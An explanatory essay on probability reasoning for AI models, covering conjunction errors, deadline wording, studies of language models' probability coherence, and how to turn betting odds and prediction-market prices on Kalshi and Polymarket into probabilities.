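A plan that needs three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of success, will probably fail, because its overall chance of success is only about 34%. Similarly, if two World Cup favourites each have a 30% chance of losing and their results are independent, both will lose 9% of the time. If the plan's steps are not independent, its chance of success could be anywhere from 10% to 70%. It is 70% if the three steps always succeed or fail together, and 10% if no two ever fail at once, because the three 30% chances of failure then add up to 90%.

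Multiplying probabilities can give a badly wrong answer when the events are related, as in elections. Suppose a party has a 70% chance of winning each of three states. If the results were independent, its chance of losing all three would be 2.7%. But the polls may overestimate the party everywhere for the same reason, such as a group of voters who don't answer surveys. If the errors were perfectly shared, the chance of losing all three would be 30%. An assistant that has only the three separate probabilities should give a range or look for a forecast of the combined result.

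Two events can never be more likely to happen together than either is to happen alone, however they are linked. People often get this wrong, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction error. In a puzzle by Tversky and Kahneman, reprinted in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Linda is a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. The extra detail lowers the probability of the story, even though it makes the story more plausible by fitting Linda's description.

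Assistants produce detailed stories easily. "Unemployment rises in the spring and the central bank cuts rates in June" may seem more convincing than "the central bank cuts rates in June", though it must be less likely. If a user asks for a scenario, the assistant should also give the probability of the main event without the details.

Splitting a risk into its causes can instead make it seem less likely. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes 13 earlier experiments by Karmarkar and Kupor. In one example, people learn that a flea bite has a 58% chance of causing an infection, and some also learn that 10% of people get it from one kind of flea, 8% from another and so on. Those who see the list think the infection is less likely, perhaps because they remember the small numbers. An assistant that lists six ways a surgery could go wrong should therefore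 display the total risk prominently.

### "By June", "in June" and "ever"

Suppose a government minister has a 5% chance of resigning in any month, provided that they are still in office. On 1 January, four similar questions have very different answers:

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Will the minister resign in June? | 3.9% |
| Will the minister resign before June? | 22.6% |
| Will the minister resign by the end of June? | 26.5% |
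| Will the minister resign by the end of the year? | 46% |

"By June" could mean either of the middle two rows, so an assistant should give a full date. The chance of a resignation in June alone is the difference between those rows, and it is below 5% because the minister may have gone before June. The monthly figure isn't enough to work out the chance that the minister will ever resign, because an election could remove them first.

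A forecast with a deadline also changes as time passes, even if nothing happens. If the minister is still in office on 1 June, the chance of a resignation by the end of June has fallen from 26.5% to 5%. The chance has fallen only because less time is left, but a user who compares the two figures may look for good news about the minister to explain the drop.

*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) calls events like this "time-varying", because they can happen at any point, and scheduled events such as elections "time-fixed". The distinction matters when people judge whether a forecast was right, because a forecast that something will happen by a deadline can come true early but can't fail until the deadline passes (Lehmann, 2025, *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*).

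Lehmann's example is a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts for California that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the forecast chance of one above 6.7 was below 10%. Places with similar forecasts and no large earthquake can't count in the forecasters' favour until 2038, so counting Ridgecrest before then can make the forecasts look too low. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance over 30 years means about 4% over the first 11. Lehmann found the same problem in 2,018 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Only 35 had come true ahead of a deadline that was still in the future, but including them made events seem 1.5 percentage points more frequent.

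### Whether models' probabilities fit together

Researchers can check a model's probabilities for contradictions without knowing what will happen. The chances that a minister will and won't resign this year must add up to 100%, and the chance of a resignation by a later deadline can't be lower than the chance of one by an earlier deadline. Probabilities that obey all such rules are called coherent, though they can still be wrong.

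The latest models give close to coherent probabilities when they have all the numbers. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on the rule that an overall probability must equal the weighted average of its conditional parts. For example, if a rate cut has a 50% chance, and a recession has a 46% chance with a cut and a 24% chance without one, the overall chance of a recession must be 35%. The models read short records, such as a fault inspection log, and estimated each part and the whole in separate conversations. When the problem stated every figure and needed only calculation, the average gap between the direct estimate of the whole and the one calculated from the parts was equivalent to about 1.4 percentage points or less near 50%.

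The gaps grew when models had to form their own numbers from phrases such as "most sources are careful", especially on questions about whether several claims were all true. On those questions, Claude Haiku 5.5's two routes differed on average by the equivalent of 50% versus 69%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by the equivalent of 50% versus 65%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 points across all the tasks. Models that reasoned at greater length weren't more coherent. A large gap was a useful warning sign, because a model's direct answer was then, on average, two to five times as far from the truth as when the gap was small.

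*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found a similar contrast in 16 slightly older models. Every model correctly repeated a probability that the scenario stated. But when the scenario didn't state one and the models were asked separately for the chances of success and failure, their two answers didn't add up to 100%. The sum averaged 110% for GPT-5.4 and 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Cho and Koshiyama add a model's estimates of the chances of success and failure, then subtract 100. They call a positive score optimism and a negative score pessimism. But a model that overrates failure by 10 points gets the same score as one that overrates success by 10, so the score can't separate optimism or pessimism from other errors. The safer conclusion is that the same model can give incompatible answers to "what's the chance this works?" and "what's the chance this fails?"

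An AI model can search the web and still give probabilities that don't add up to 100% when they should. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and nearly 1,600 forecasting questions, along with opposites and other related versions of them. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite should have totaled 100%, but the totals were off by about 22 points, using an average that gives large misses more weight. For sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the totals were off by about 47 points on the same measure.

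For nested events, such as winning an election by at least 5%, which implies winning by at least 1%, the violations averaged only 1.9 points. Deadlines nest in the same way. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which older models predicted that sports records would get better and then worse again.

AI models now make fewer errors than people when judging the probability that two events will both happen, which can't be higher than the probability of either event alone. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements broke this rule, compared with 58.5% of people's. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests, five models broke it 0% to 10% of the time.

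Some of that success could come from recognising famous puzzles. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a choice between an occupation and the same occupation plus membership of an activist group. Jev chose correctly all 500 times in the original version and wrongly all 500 times in an edited version. This is only one model and one puzzle, but it shows that a perfect score on a well-known question can reveal very little.

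Jhang wrote new puzzles to avoid this. One describes Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asks how likely it is that he drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. The score was the probability a model gave to both being true minus the probability it gave to the less likely one alone, so it should never be above zero. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2.3 to 3.4 points higher on average when the questions came in separate conversations than when they came together. This doesn't mean that the models usually broke the rule. Sonnet's average, for example, was below zero even with separate conversations.

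Users normally ask one question at a time and often add personal remarks. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) studied both habits by asking 15 models about stock returns. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance of a small fall, a 38% chance of a small rise and an 82% chance of one or the other. The last figure should have been 78%, the sum of the first two.

The researchers scored each model by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. The score is also the amount by which at least one of those probabilities would have to change for all of them to be consistent with each other. Scores ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

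Further tests on GPT-OSS-120B showed that its answers were less coherent when questions linked two days or two stocks. Irrelevant remarks, including "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", also made its answers less coherent, and the worst of them increased the incoherence score roughly tenfold. Asking about all 14 outcomes for the next day in a single prompt almost eliminated the contradictions.

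An assistant could use the same remedy by estimating the probability of the opposite outcome, and of the event happening by nearby deadlines, before it answers. But if the estimates contradict each other, forcing them to agree may make a good one worse. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction, but makes the first answer worse if 40% was right. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a second model to read the reasoning behind each forecast and revise the forecasts together. This cut contradictions by 82% to 90% and reduced the forecasts' average squared error by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%.

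Estimates over long periods may need special care. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) compared a model's estimates for cancer patients with what happened to them. The estimates were closest over the first three years in one group of patients and the first five in another, and became increasingly pessimistic after that. One possible cause is the error in the heart drug example. People at the highest risk tend to die early, so applying the first years' death rate to the survivors would make their prospects look too poor. The study doesn't establish whether the model made this mistake, but a patient asking about ten-year survival should get a figure based on ten years of patient follow-up, if one exists.

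All of these tests asked models for probabilities, so they don't show what an assistant volunteers when a user mentions that a house has "only a 1% flood risk" and asks for help comparing mortgages. Any current model can calculate that a 1% yearly risk becomes a 26% chance of at least one flood over a 30-year loan (1 − 0.99^30), but the user benefits only if the assistant notices that the calculation is relevant and mentions the result without being asked.

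## Turning betting odds and contract prices into probabilities

Betting odds and contract prices are amounts of money, so an assistant has to convert them into probabilities to answer a question like "My team is +170, how likely are they to win?" The arithmetic is simple, but the result still includes a bookmaker's profit or a market's trading costs.

### Three ways to write the same odds

Suppose a bookmaker offers odds on a tennis match between Ada, the favourite, and Bea. The odds look different in different countries:

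| Format | Ada | Bea | What Bea's odds mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal | 1.50 | 2.70 | A winning $1 bet returns $2.70, including the $1 stake |
| Fractional | 1/2 | 17/10 | A winning $10 bet earns a profit of $17 |
| American | −200 | +170 | A winning $100 bet earns a profit of $170 |

A minus sign in American odds reverses the meaning, so −200 means that a bettor must stake $200 to earn a profit of $100.

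In every format, the implied probability is the stake divided by the total return:

decimal odds d: 1 / d

fractional odds a/b: b / (a + b)

American odds −A: A / (A + 100)

American odds +B: 100 / (B + 100)

For Ada, the formulas give 1/1.50, 2/3 and 200/300, which all equal 66.7%. For Bea, they give 1/2.70, 10/27 and 100/270, which all equal 37.0%. These percentages are break-even win rates, so someone who repeatedly bets on Bea at these odds must win at least 37% of the time to avoid losing money.

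Fractional odds are the easiest to misread, because 1/2 looks like a 50% chance. A program can also misread them. If it converts 5/2 to 2.5 and treats that as decimal odds, it will calculate a 40% chance instead of the correct 28.6%. An assistant has to identify the format before it calculates a probability.

### Removing the bookmaker's margin

One of the two players must win, so their true chances total 100%. The implied probabilities total 103.7%, and the extra 3.7% is the overround, which is how the bookmaker makes money. If customers stake $66.67 on Ada and $37.04 on Bea, the bookmaker collects $103.71 and pays out $100 whoever wins.

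The simplest correction is to divide each implied probability by the total:

Ada: 66.7 / 103.7 = 64.3%

Bea: 37.0 / 103.7 = 35.7%

This correction assumes that the bookmaker has inflated both chances by the same proportion. The power method instead raises each implied probability to the same power, set so that the results total 100%. This lowers the probabilities of unlikely outcomes by a larger proportion. For this match, the power is about 1.06, which gives chances of 65.1% and 34.9%.

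That difference doesn't matter to someone choosing whom to support, and if both players had the same odds, both methods would give exactly 50%. The methods differ more when the overround is large and some outcomes are unlikely. For example, if the favourite in a horse race has an implied probability of 60% and six outsiders have 10% each, the total is 120%. Scaling gives the favourite 50% and each outsider 8.3%, while the power method gives 56% and 7.3%.

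The odds alone can't show which answer is better. The power method suits markets with a favourite-longshot bias, where unlikely outcomes are overpriced and likely ones underpriced. Without evidence of that bias, an assistant could say the favourite has "a bit more than an even chance" and explain that the exact figure depends on the method.

Leaving out an outcome is a more serious mistake. Suppose a football match has decimal odds of 2.10 on the home team, 3.60 on the away team and 3.50 on a draw. The three implied probabilities total 104%, and scaling them to total 100% gives the home team a 46% chance. If the user mentions only the two teams and the assistant scales just those two probabilities to total 100%, the home team's chance becomes 63%.

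When a user gives the odds for only one side, as in "my team is +170", the assistant can't calculate the overround. It can say that the odds imply 37% and that the true probability is probably a little lower.

### The several prices of one contract

Event contracts, which pay $1 if something happens, trade on exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi. Traders, rather than a bookmaker, set the prices by posting offers to buy or sell in a list called the order book. The highest price anyone is offering to pay is the bid, the lowest price at which anyone will sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A contract can have four different prices at once: the bid, the ask, the midpoint between them, and the price of the last trade.

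Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between the bid and the ask as the probability. In its example, the bid is 34 cents and the ask is 40 cents, so the site shows 37%, although a buyer would pay 40 cents and a seller would receive 34. If the spread is wider than 10 cents, the site shows the price of the last trade instead.

This rule can make the displayed chance jump for no good reason. Suppose the bid is 30 cents, the ask is 40 cents and the last trade, from yesterday, was at 45 cents. The site shows 35%. Then the person bidding 30 cents withdraws, which leaves a best bid of 28 cents and a spread of 12 cents. The site switches to yesterday's trade price and shows 45%, a rise of 10 points, even though the only change was one withdrawn bid.

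It is less clear which price Kalshi displays. Kalshi's *Price Graph* describes the percentages on its graphs as traders' consensus beliefs and cautions that they "don't offer absolute probabilities", but it doesn't specify whether they are midpoints or last trades. The data Kalshi supplies to other programs has separate fields for the bid, the ask and the last price, but none for the midpoint. Its price history records actual trade prices and may be blank for periods without trades. An assistant that quotes the last price from this data may be reporting a trade from days ago, even if the bid and ask have moved since.

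Stokastic's *Kalshi Implied Probability* (2026), a guide for fantasy sports players, recommends quoting the midpoint between the bid and ask prices. Its example is a Kalshi contract on the Los Angeles Rams winning the Super Bowl, which in August 2026 had a bid of 15 cents and an ask of 16. With a spread that narrow, the bid, ask and midpoint all give nearly the same probability.

When the spread is wide, even the midpoint is a weak guide to the probability. If the bid is 20 cents and the ask is 60, the midpoint is 40, but no trader has offered to buy or sell near that price. Someone could move the midpoint to 55 for a few dollars by bidding 50 cents for a handful of contracts. Dubach argues more generally, in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, that the more it costs to trade, the less of traders' information ends up in the price. People who know something have no reason to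 trade on it if the spread would cancel out their profit.

An assistant that can see the order book should tell the user when the spread is wide. "Buyers are offering 20 cents and sellers want 60, so this market doesn't give a useful estimate" is more accurate than "the market gives it a 40% chance".

### Prices that don't add up to $1

The event will either happen or not, so a Yes contract and a No contract on it should cost $1 together. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, Yes has a bid of 71 cents and an ask of 74, while No has a bid of 26 cents and an ask of 29. Buying both costs $1.03, and selling both brings in 97 cents. The Yes and No prices reflect the same offers, because a bid to buy Yes for 71 cents is equivalent to an offer to sell No for 29. The midpoints, 72.5 and 27.5 cents, add up to $1. If a user notices that the two buying prices total 103%, the extra 3% is the spread,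 which costs traders money much as the overround does.

Elections and tournaments have many possible winners, each with a separate contract and its own buyers and sellers. If three candidates trade at 50, 30 and 16 cents and one of them must win, a trader can buy all three for 96 cents and be certain to receive $1. Making a risk-free profit this way is called arbitrage. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, by Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, estimates that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025.

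Traders' purchases push the total price back towards $1, but not all the way. A trader can't buy all three contracts in a single step, so one purchase may go through while the price of another rises. Fees and spreads also make small mismatches unprofitable to correct.

A minimum price of one cent can also make long shots look too likely, which adds up in a long list. Suppose 20 of the 32 teams that could win the Super Bowl each have a 0.1% chance and last traded at one cent. Together, they cost 20 cents but have only a 2% chance of including the winner. If the other 12 teams' prices are accurate, all 32 add up to $1.18, and dividing each price by 1.18 would cut a favourite's correct 20% to 17%. The power method would distort the favourite's probability less, as would leaving its price unadjusted.

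A list may also leave out some outcomes. One platform might list every candidate, while another groups the minor ones under "other". An assistant that leaves out "other" when it scales the candidates' prices to total 100% makes the same mistake as leaving out the draw.

### Fees, waiting and insurance

A contract's price can differ from the probability that traders would give if asked, even when the contract has a tiny spread and plenty of trading.

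One reason is fees. Kalshi charges a fee on a contract's expected earnings, and the general formula for one contract is:

fee = 0.07 × price × (1 − price)

At 50 cents, the fee is 1.75 cents, so a buyer of Yes needs to believe the chance is above 51.75%, and a buyer of No needs to believe it is below 48.25%. Traders whose estimates fall between those figures have no reason to buy either, so a price of 50 cents may not move when traders' beliefs shift by a percentage point.

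The spread widens this range. In the order book with the 71-cent bid and the 74-cent ask, Yes costs about 75.3 cents with the fee, and No costs about 30.4 cents. Someone who believes the chance is between 69.6% and 75.3% would expect to lose money by buying either one. The midpoint of 72.5% is a reasonable summary of this market, but the decimal place is not informative.

Another reason is that a contract ties up money until it pays out. Suppose an event has a 97% chance of happening, the contract pays in a year and a trader can earn 5% interest elsewhere. The most that the contract is worth to this trader today is:

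0.97 / 1.05 = 0.924, or about 92 cents

Traders who agree that an event has a 97% chance of happening will therefore stop buying at 92 cents, and an assistant that reads the price as a 92% chance would be five points too low. It would also put the chance that the event doesn't happen at 8% instead of 3%, nearly three times too high. If the contract paid out in a week, the price would be only about a tenth of a cent below 97 cents.

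This problem mainly affects long contracts on events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. The platforms create contracts in pairs, with each dollar backing one Yes and one No, so if Yes costs 92 cents, somebody must be willing to hold No for 8. A person who also believed in the 97% chance would not buy No at that price. The price can stay at 92 cents only if some traders are more doubtful, or if some owners of Yes sell to get their money early. For an event with a 50% chance, buyers of Yes and No want the same discount, so waiting doesn't push the price either way.

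Some platforms reduce this discount by paying interest. In December 2025, Kalshi paid eligible American users with at least $250 a variable rate of 3.25% on both their cash and the value of their open contracts. The trader who could earn 5% elsewhere would then pay about 95 cents for the 97% contract. A trader who could earn only 3.25% elsewhere would have no reason to demand a discount.

People also trade for reasons other than profit. The organiser of an outdoor festival might pay 13 cents for a contract on a storm that has a 10% chance of happening. The organiser expects to lose 3 cents per contract but, as with insurance, gets a payout if the storm hits. If many people want that protection and few want to sell it, the price will stay above 10 cents even if everybody agrees on the chance. Kalshi lists this kind of hedging and traders' limited funds among the reasons Yes and No prices can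 fail to match.

### When traders disagree

Traders usually disagree about the chance of an event, and the contract price need not equal the average of their beliefs. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) cites a 2006 paper by the economist Charles Manski that showed why.

Suppose 100 traders each stake $100 on whichever side of an election market they think is underpriced. Of these, 62 believe that a party has a 65% chance of winning, and the other 38 believe that it has a 5% chance, so the average belief is 42%. At a Yes price of 62 cents, the 62 optimists spend $6,200 on 10,000 Yes contracts, and the 38 pessimists spend $3,800 on 10,000 No contracts at 38 cents each. Every Yes has a matching No, so the price settles at 62 cents, 20 points above the average belief.

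Manski's model generalises this. Let p be the price and s the share of all the money that belongs to traders who think the chance is higher than p. For each dollar in the market, the optimists buy s/p Yes contracts and the pessimists buy (1 − s)/(1 − p) No contracts. These numbers must be equal, which is possible only if s = p. A price of 62 cents therefore means that traders with 62% of the money think the chance is above 62%, but it doesn't show how far above. If traders' budgets are unrelated to their beliefs, the average belief could be anywhere in this range:

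p² ≤ average belief ≤ 2p − p²

The average estimate is lowest if all the optimists put the probability just above the price and all the pessimists put it at zero. It is highest if all the optimists are certain that the event will happen and all the pessimists put the probability just below the price. At a price of 62 cents, the average could be anywhere from 38% to 86%.

The economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that real traders don't behave like this. Someone who thinks a contract is worth 65 cents doesn't stake everything they have to buy it at 62. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed instead that traders are cautious in a particular way. Each extra dollar matters less to them the richer they are, so they bet more when the price looks further from the truth. A trader who believes the chance is q then stakes this share of their money:

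on Yes, if q is above p: (q − p) / (1 − p)

on No, if q is below p: (p − q) / p

Under this assumption, the price equals the average belief, as long as richer traders' views don't differ systematically from poorer traders' views. With the same 100 traders, the price settles at 42 cents. The optimists stake about 39% of their money and the pessimists about 88%, because the pessimists see a much bigger bargain. Each side ends up with about 5,800 contracts.

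So the same beliefs can produce a price of 62 or 42 cents, depending on how boldly people bet. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other degrees of caution and other spreads of belief, and found that the price was usually close to the average belief. Their assumption about betting is more realistic than Manski's, and the example above exaggerates the problem because its traders disagree so strongly. In either model, the price must lie between the lowest and highest beliefs, so if all the traders put the chance between 58% and 66%, the price can't be more than 8 points from their average. There is most reason to be careful about reading a price as a probability when traders are deeply divided, but you can't tell from the price whether they are.

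Both models also assume that everybody trades at the same price. On Kalshi, some traders post offers and others accept them, so buyers and sellers face different prices. Burgi, Deng and Whelan built a model of this in which people's beliefs determine whether they post an offer, accept one or stay out. Modest disagreement and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities were enough to reproduce the favourite-longshot pattern in Kalshi's prices.

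An assistant can usually say, "traders are pricing this at 62 cents, which suggests a chance of roughly 60%." A price can't show that "the average trader thinks there is a 62% chance," and the average belief could be mistaken anyway. It is wrong to say that "62% of traders think the party will win." Even in Manski's model, 62% is the share of traders, weighted by money, who think the chance is above 62%.

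### The rule that decides who gets paid

An event contract pays out according to its resolution rule, which may not match the event a user has in mind. The price is therefore closest to the probability that the platform will rule "yes".

*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of contracts on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi's contracts use the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's use the one at LaGuardia Airport. The two stations often record different temperatures.

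Suppose both platforms offer a contract on the temperature reaching 90°F tomorrow. Yes costs 55 cents on Kalshi and 62 cents on Polymarket. A trader who thinks that the contracts are identical buys Yes on Kalshi for 55 cents and No on Polymarket for 38. That costs 93 cents, and the trader expects to receive $1 whatever the weather. Now imagine 100 days with the same forecast:

| Where it reaches 90°F | Days | Yes on Kalshi pays | No on Polymarket pays | Total |
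|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stations | 52 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| Neither station | 35 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Only LaGuardia | 10 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only Central Park | 3 | $1 | $1 | $2 |

The trader loses everything on 10 days out of 100, but the average payout is 93 cents, the same as the cost of the contracts, so the trade breaks even on average. Both prices are correct, because Central Park reaches 90°F on 55 of the 100 days and LaGuardia on 62. An assistant should not average them into "a 58.5% chance of 90°F in New York", because that figure is wrong for both places. It should name the station, and give the LaGuardia figure to a user who lives near the airport.

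A difference in price doesn't prove that two contracts have different rules. Gebele and Matthes matched contracts from ten platforms, covering more than 100,000 events between 2018 and 2025, and found that about 6% of events were listed on more than one platform at the same time. Even when two contracts had equivalent rules, their prices differed by 2–4% on average. These gaps can persist because a trader who buys Yes on one platform and No on another can't cancel one against the other and has to leave money in both until the event is over.

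Gebele and Matthes identify three parts of a contract's rules that can differ: the source that settles the question, the cutoff time and the treatment of exceptions. One contract on a minister resigning by 30 June might count an announcement made by that date, while another might require the minister to have left office by then. If the minister announces on 29 June that they will leave in August, only the first contract pays.

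The source used to settle a contract can matter even for facts that seem easy to check. Kalshi settles its cryptocurrency contracts on a 60-second average of an index that combines several exchanges, so Bitcoin could briefly pass $100,000 on a user's trading app without counting. Its contracts on the most popular song on Spotify use the charts on Spotify's website, not those in the mobile app. Each contract's page briefly summarizes the rules, but Kalshi notes that the summary doesn't contain the full text, and staff sometimes add clarifications when traders are confused. An assistant that has read only the title or the summary can't be sure what the price refers to.

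A contract's rules may also not cover what happens. Kalshi decides the outcome from the rules and the named source. On Polymarket, somebody proposes an outcome, and if anyone challenges it, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA can vote on the answer. Saguillo and colleagues describe a Polymarket contract on the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship, where Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners. The contract allowed only one winner, so even someone who had correctly predicted that Carlsen would win depended on the platform picking him.

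## Telling a reader what a market price shows

In July 2026, ChatGPT began showing market odds to people who hadn't asked for them. According to DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results* (2026), a search for "France vs Spain World Cup" showed a card with France at a 59% chance of reaching the final and Spain at 41%. A search for "World Cup Wednesday" showed a card for the other semi-final, with England at 55% and Argentina at 45%. Both cards named Kalshi as the source but didn't link to it. Google had already added Kalshi and Polymarket prices to its finance service, where it invites people to ask about future events and "harness the wisdom of the crowds".

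People who see these percentages need to know what event each one refers to and how far they can trust it.

### Two favourites that lost

France and England both lost. Spain won 2–0 in the match that The Irish Times' *World Cup semi-final* (2026) covered live, and Argentina beat England 2–1 with a goal in the 92nd minute, as Hunt (2026), in *Match Centre*, recorded. A user might conclude that the odds were worthless. But if the two results were independent, the chance that both favourites would lose was:

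0.41 × 0.45 = 18%

That is slightly more than the chance of rolling a six with one die, so the results are weak evidence against the prices. Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that Kalshi's prices were right and that both matches were coin tosses. Coin tosses would produce two defeats 25% of the time, so the results should raise their belief in coin tosses from 50% to only about 58%. A reader would need around 200 matches to tell with reasonable confidence whether favourites win 57% of the time or 50%, and the whole tournament had 104.

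The word "win" could also mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi’s World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (2026) described 59% as France's chance of beating Spain, but the card gave the chance of advancing, which includes extra time and penalties. *World Cup Semifinal Props Today* (Green, 2026) reported that prediction markets gave France only a 41% chance of winning in normal time. So France would probably reach the final, but would probably not win within 90 minutes. Someone who read 59% as the chance of a win in normal time would have been 18 points too high, although the difference didn't matter because neither match went to extra time.

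DeFi Rate also found that the cards differed from Kalshi's own site by about one percentage point, perhaps because they didn't update immediately. A short delay is harmless on the morning of a match, but during play a single goal can move a price by tens of points, so an assistant should give the time of any price it quotes.

### How often contracts come true

Researchers judge whether prices are well calibrated by grouping many contracts by price and checking how many came true. Le did this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. On Kalshi, political contracts at 75 cents came true about 89% of the time, while weather contracts at the same price came true about 69% of the time. Averaged over all prices, the gap between price and outcome was about 12 percentage points for politics and roughly 2 points or less for sports, finance, weather, entertainment and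 cryptocurrency.

Political prices tend to be too close to 50%. Le's correction converts the price to odds and raises them to a power b:

corrected odds = (price / (1 − price))^b

If b is above 1, the correction moves the probability away from 50%, and if b is below 1, it moves it towards 50%. For political contracts between two days and a month before they close, b is 1.83. A price of 75 cents is equivalent to odds of 3 to 1, and 3^1.83 is about 7.5, so the corrected probability is 7.5 / 8.5, or 88%. For weather contracts three to six hours before they close, b is 0.73:

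| Price | Politics, 2 days to 1 month before closing | Weather, 3 to 6 hours before closing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 2% | 17% |
| 25 cents | 12% | 31% |
| 50 cents | 50% | 50% |
| 75 cents | 88% | 69% |
| 90 cents | 98% | 83% |

The full formula has a second term that moves all the probabilities up or down, which the table leaves out.

The number of trades makes the political figures look more certain than they are. A million trades on one election depend on a single result, and Kalshi's political trades came from only about 850 separate events. When Le allowed for this, the margins of error grew roughly fiftyfold. The general pattern held and also appeared on Polymarket, but it varied within politics. For contracts on the Electoral College, b ranged from 1.53 to 2.87, depending on how long they had left. For contracts on the Trump administration, b ranged from 0.54 to 1.64, so some of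 those prices were too extreme.

In sports, prices are reliable for most of a game. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on American basketball, baseball and ice hockey from spring 2026. Between four hours and half an hour before the end of a game, prices closely matched how often teams won. But in the last ten minutes of hockey games, teams priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never won.

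Moshrefi suggests that people who have bet on the losing team overpay for bets on the leading team, as a kind of insurance. However, that would make the leading team too expensive, and in the data it was too cheap.

The way the study measures time could explain much of the pattern instead. Suppose a hockey team is losing by one goal near the end of normal time, and its contract costs 20 cents. In 100 such games, the team equalises in 40 and wins 20 of those in overtime, so the price is exactly right. But the 40 games that go to overtime last longer, so their 20-cent trades happen more than ten minutes before the game ends. The "last ten minutes" group therefore includes only the other 60 games, all of which the team loses. Nobody watching live can tell which games will fall into that group, so an assistant shouldn't tell a user that a team at 20 cents has no chance.

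A parlay pays out only if several results all happen. Moshrefi also found that Kalshi's parlays on separate games cost more than the product of the individual prices, and that the markup grew with the number of games. Parlays matter more now because they were among the fastest-growing bets during the World Cup, according to *Prediction markets Swell to 27% of sports bets during World Cup* (Popper and Cresswell, 2026). If a user asks for the chance that France and England both advance, multiplying 59% by 55% to get 32% is safer than quoting the price of a parlay.

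Errors in weather markets tend to go the other way from those in political markets. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied 8.5 million trades on the highest daily temperature in ten cities. Each contract covers one range of temperatures. Six hours before the day's peak, contracts trading between 75 and 95 cents paid out about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied, so a price of 85 cents meant a chance of roughly 75%. Le suggests that traders overreact to weather forecasts. Qiu and Qiu didn't test whether the market predicts temperatures better than a public forecast does, so an assistant asked about tomorrow's weather should start with the forecast.

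### Contracts that cost a few cents

Le's results for political markets fit the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes are overpriced and likely ones underpriced. The bias has long been well documented in horse racing, but it is harder to establish on Polymarket.

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had kept the contract until it paid out or expired. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, and purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents per dollar. The 95% confidence interval for the loss includes zero, because a few heavily traded events have a big influence on the total.

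The result also depends on how the researchers grouped the contracts. The long shots lost 6.3% when every contract counted equally, regardless of how much people had spent on it. When the researchers first combined related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, and then counted every event equally, the long shots gained 4.1%.

Counting each event equally, rather than each contract, can turn an average loss into an average gain. Suppose one election has 20 outsiders at 4 cents each, and none of them wins. Another 20 events have one 4-cent outsider each, and one of those outsiders wins. Someone who buys all 40 contracts pays $1.60 and gets back $1, a loss of 37.5%. But if each event counts equally, the election is one loss of 100% among 21 events. Nineteen of the others also lose 100%, and the last gains 2,400%, so the average is a gain of 19%.

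In the real data, too, long shots did worse in events with many contracts. An assistant should therefore be more suspicious of a 4-cent price for one of 30 presidential candidates than of the same price for a standalone event. The category also matters, since long shots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but made money in sports, whether the researchers weighted contracts equally or by spending.

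These differences matter more to a trader than to someone who only wants to know the chance. For a 5-cent contract, the three results imply probabilities of 4.0%, 4.7% and 5.2%. "About 4 or 5%" is reasonably close to all three.

### Correcting a price or warning about it

If political contracts priced at 75 cents have come true 89% of the time, an assistant that reports "a 75% chance" may mislead the user, even though it quoted the price correctly. That is a good reason to adjust the price, and Le provides a formula for doing so. Le also advises against treating market prices as probabilities without considering the type of event and the time left.

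But a correction based on old trades can go wrong. A known bias may shrink as traders profit from it, and Le considers it an open question whether the patterns will last. The assistant would also need to choose the right group of past contracts, which is difficult when two kinds of political contract need corrections in opposite directions.

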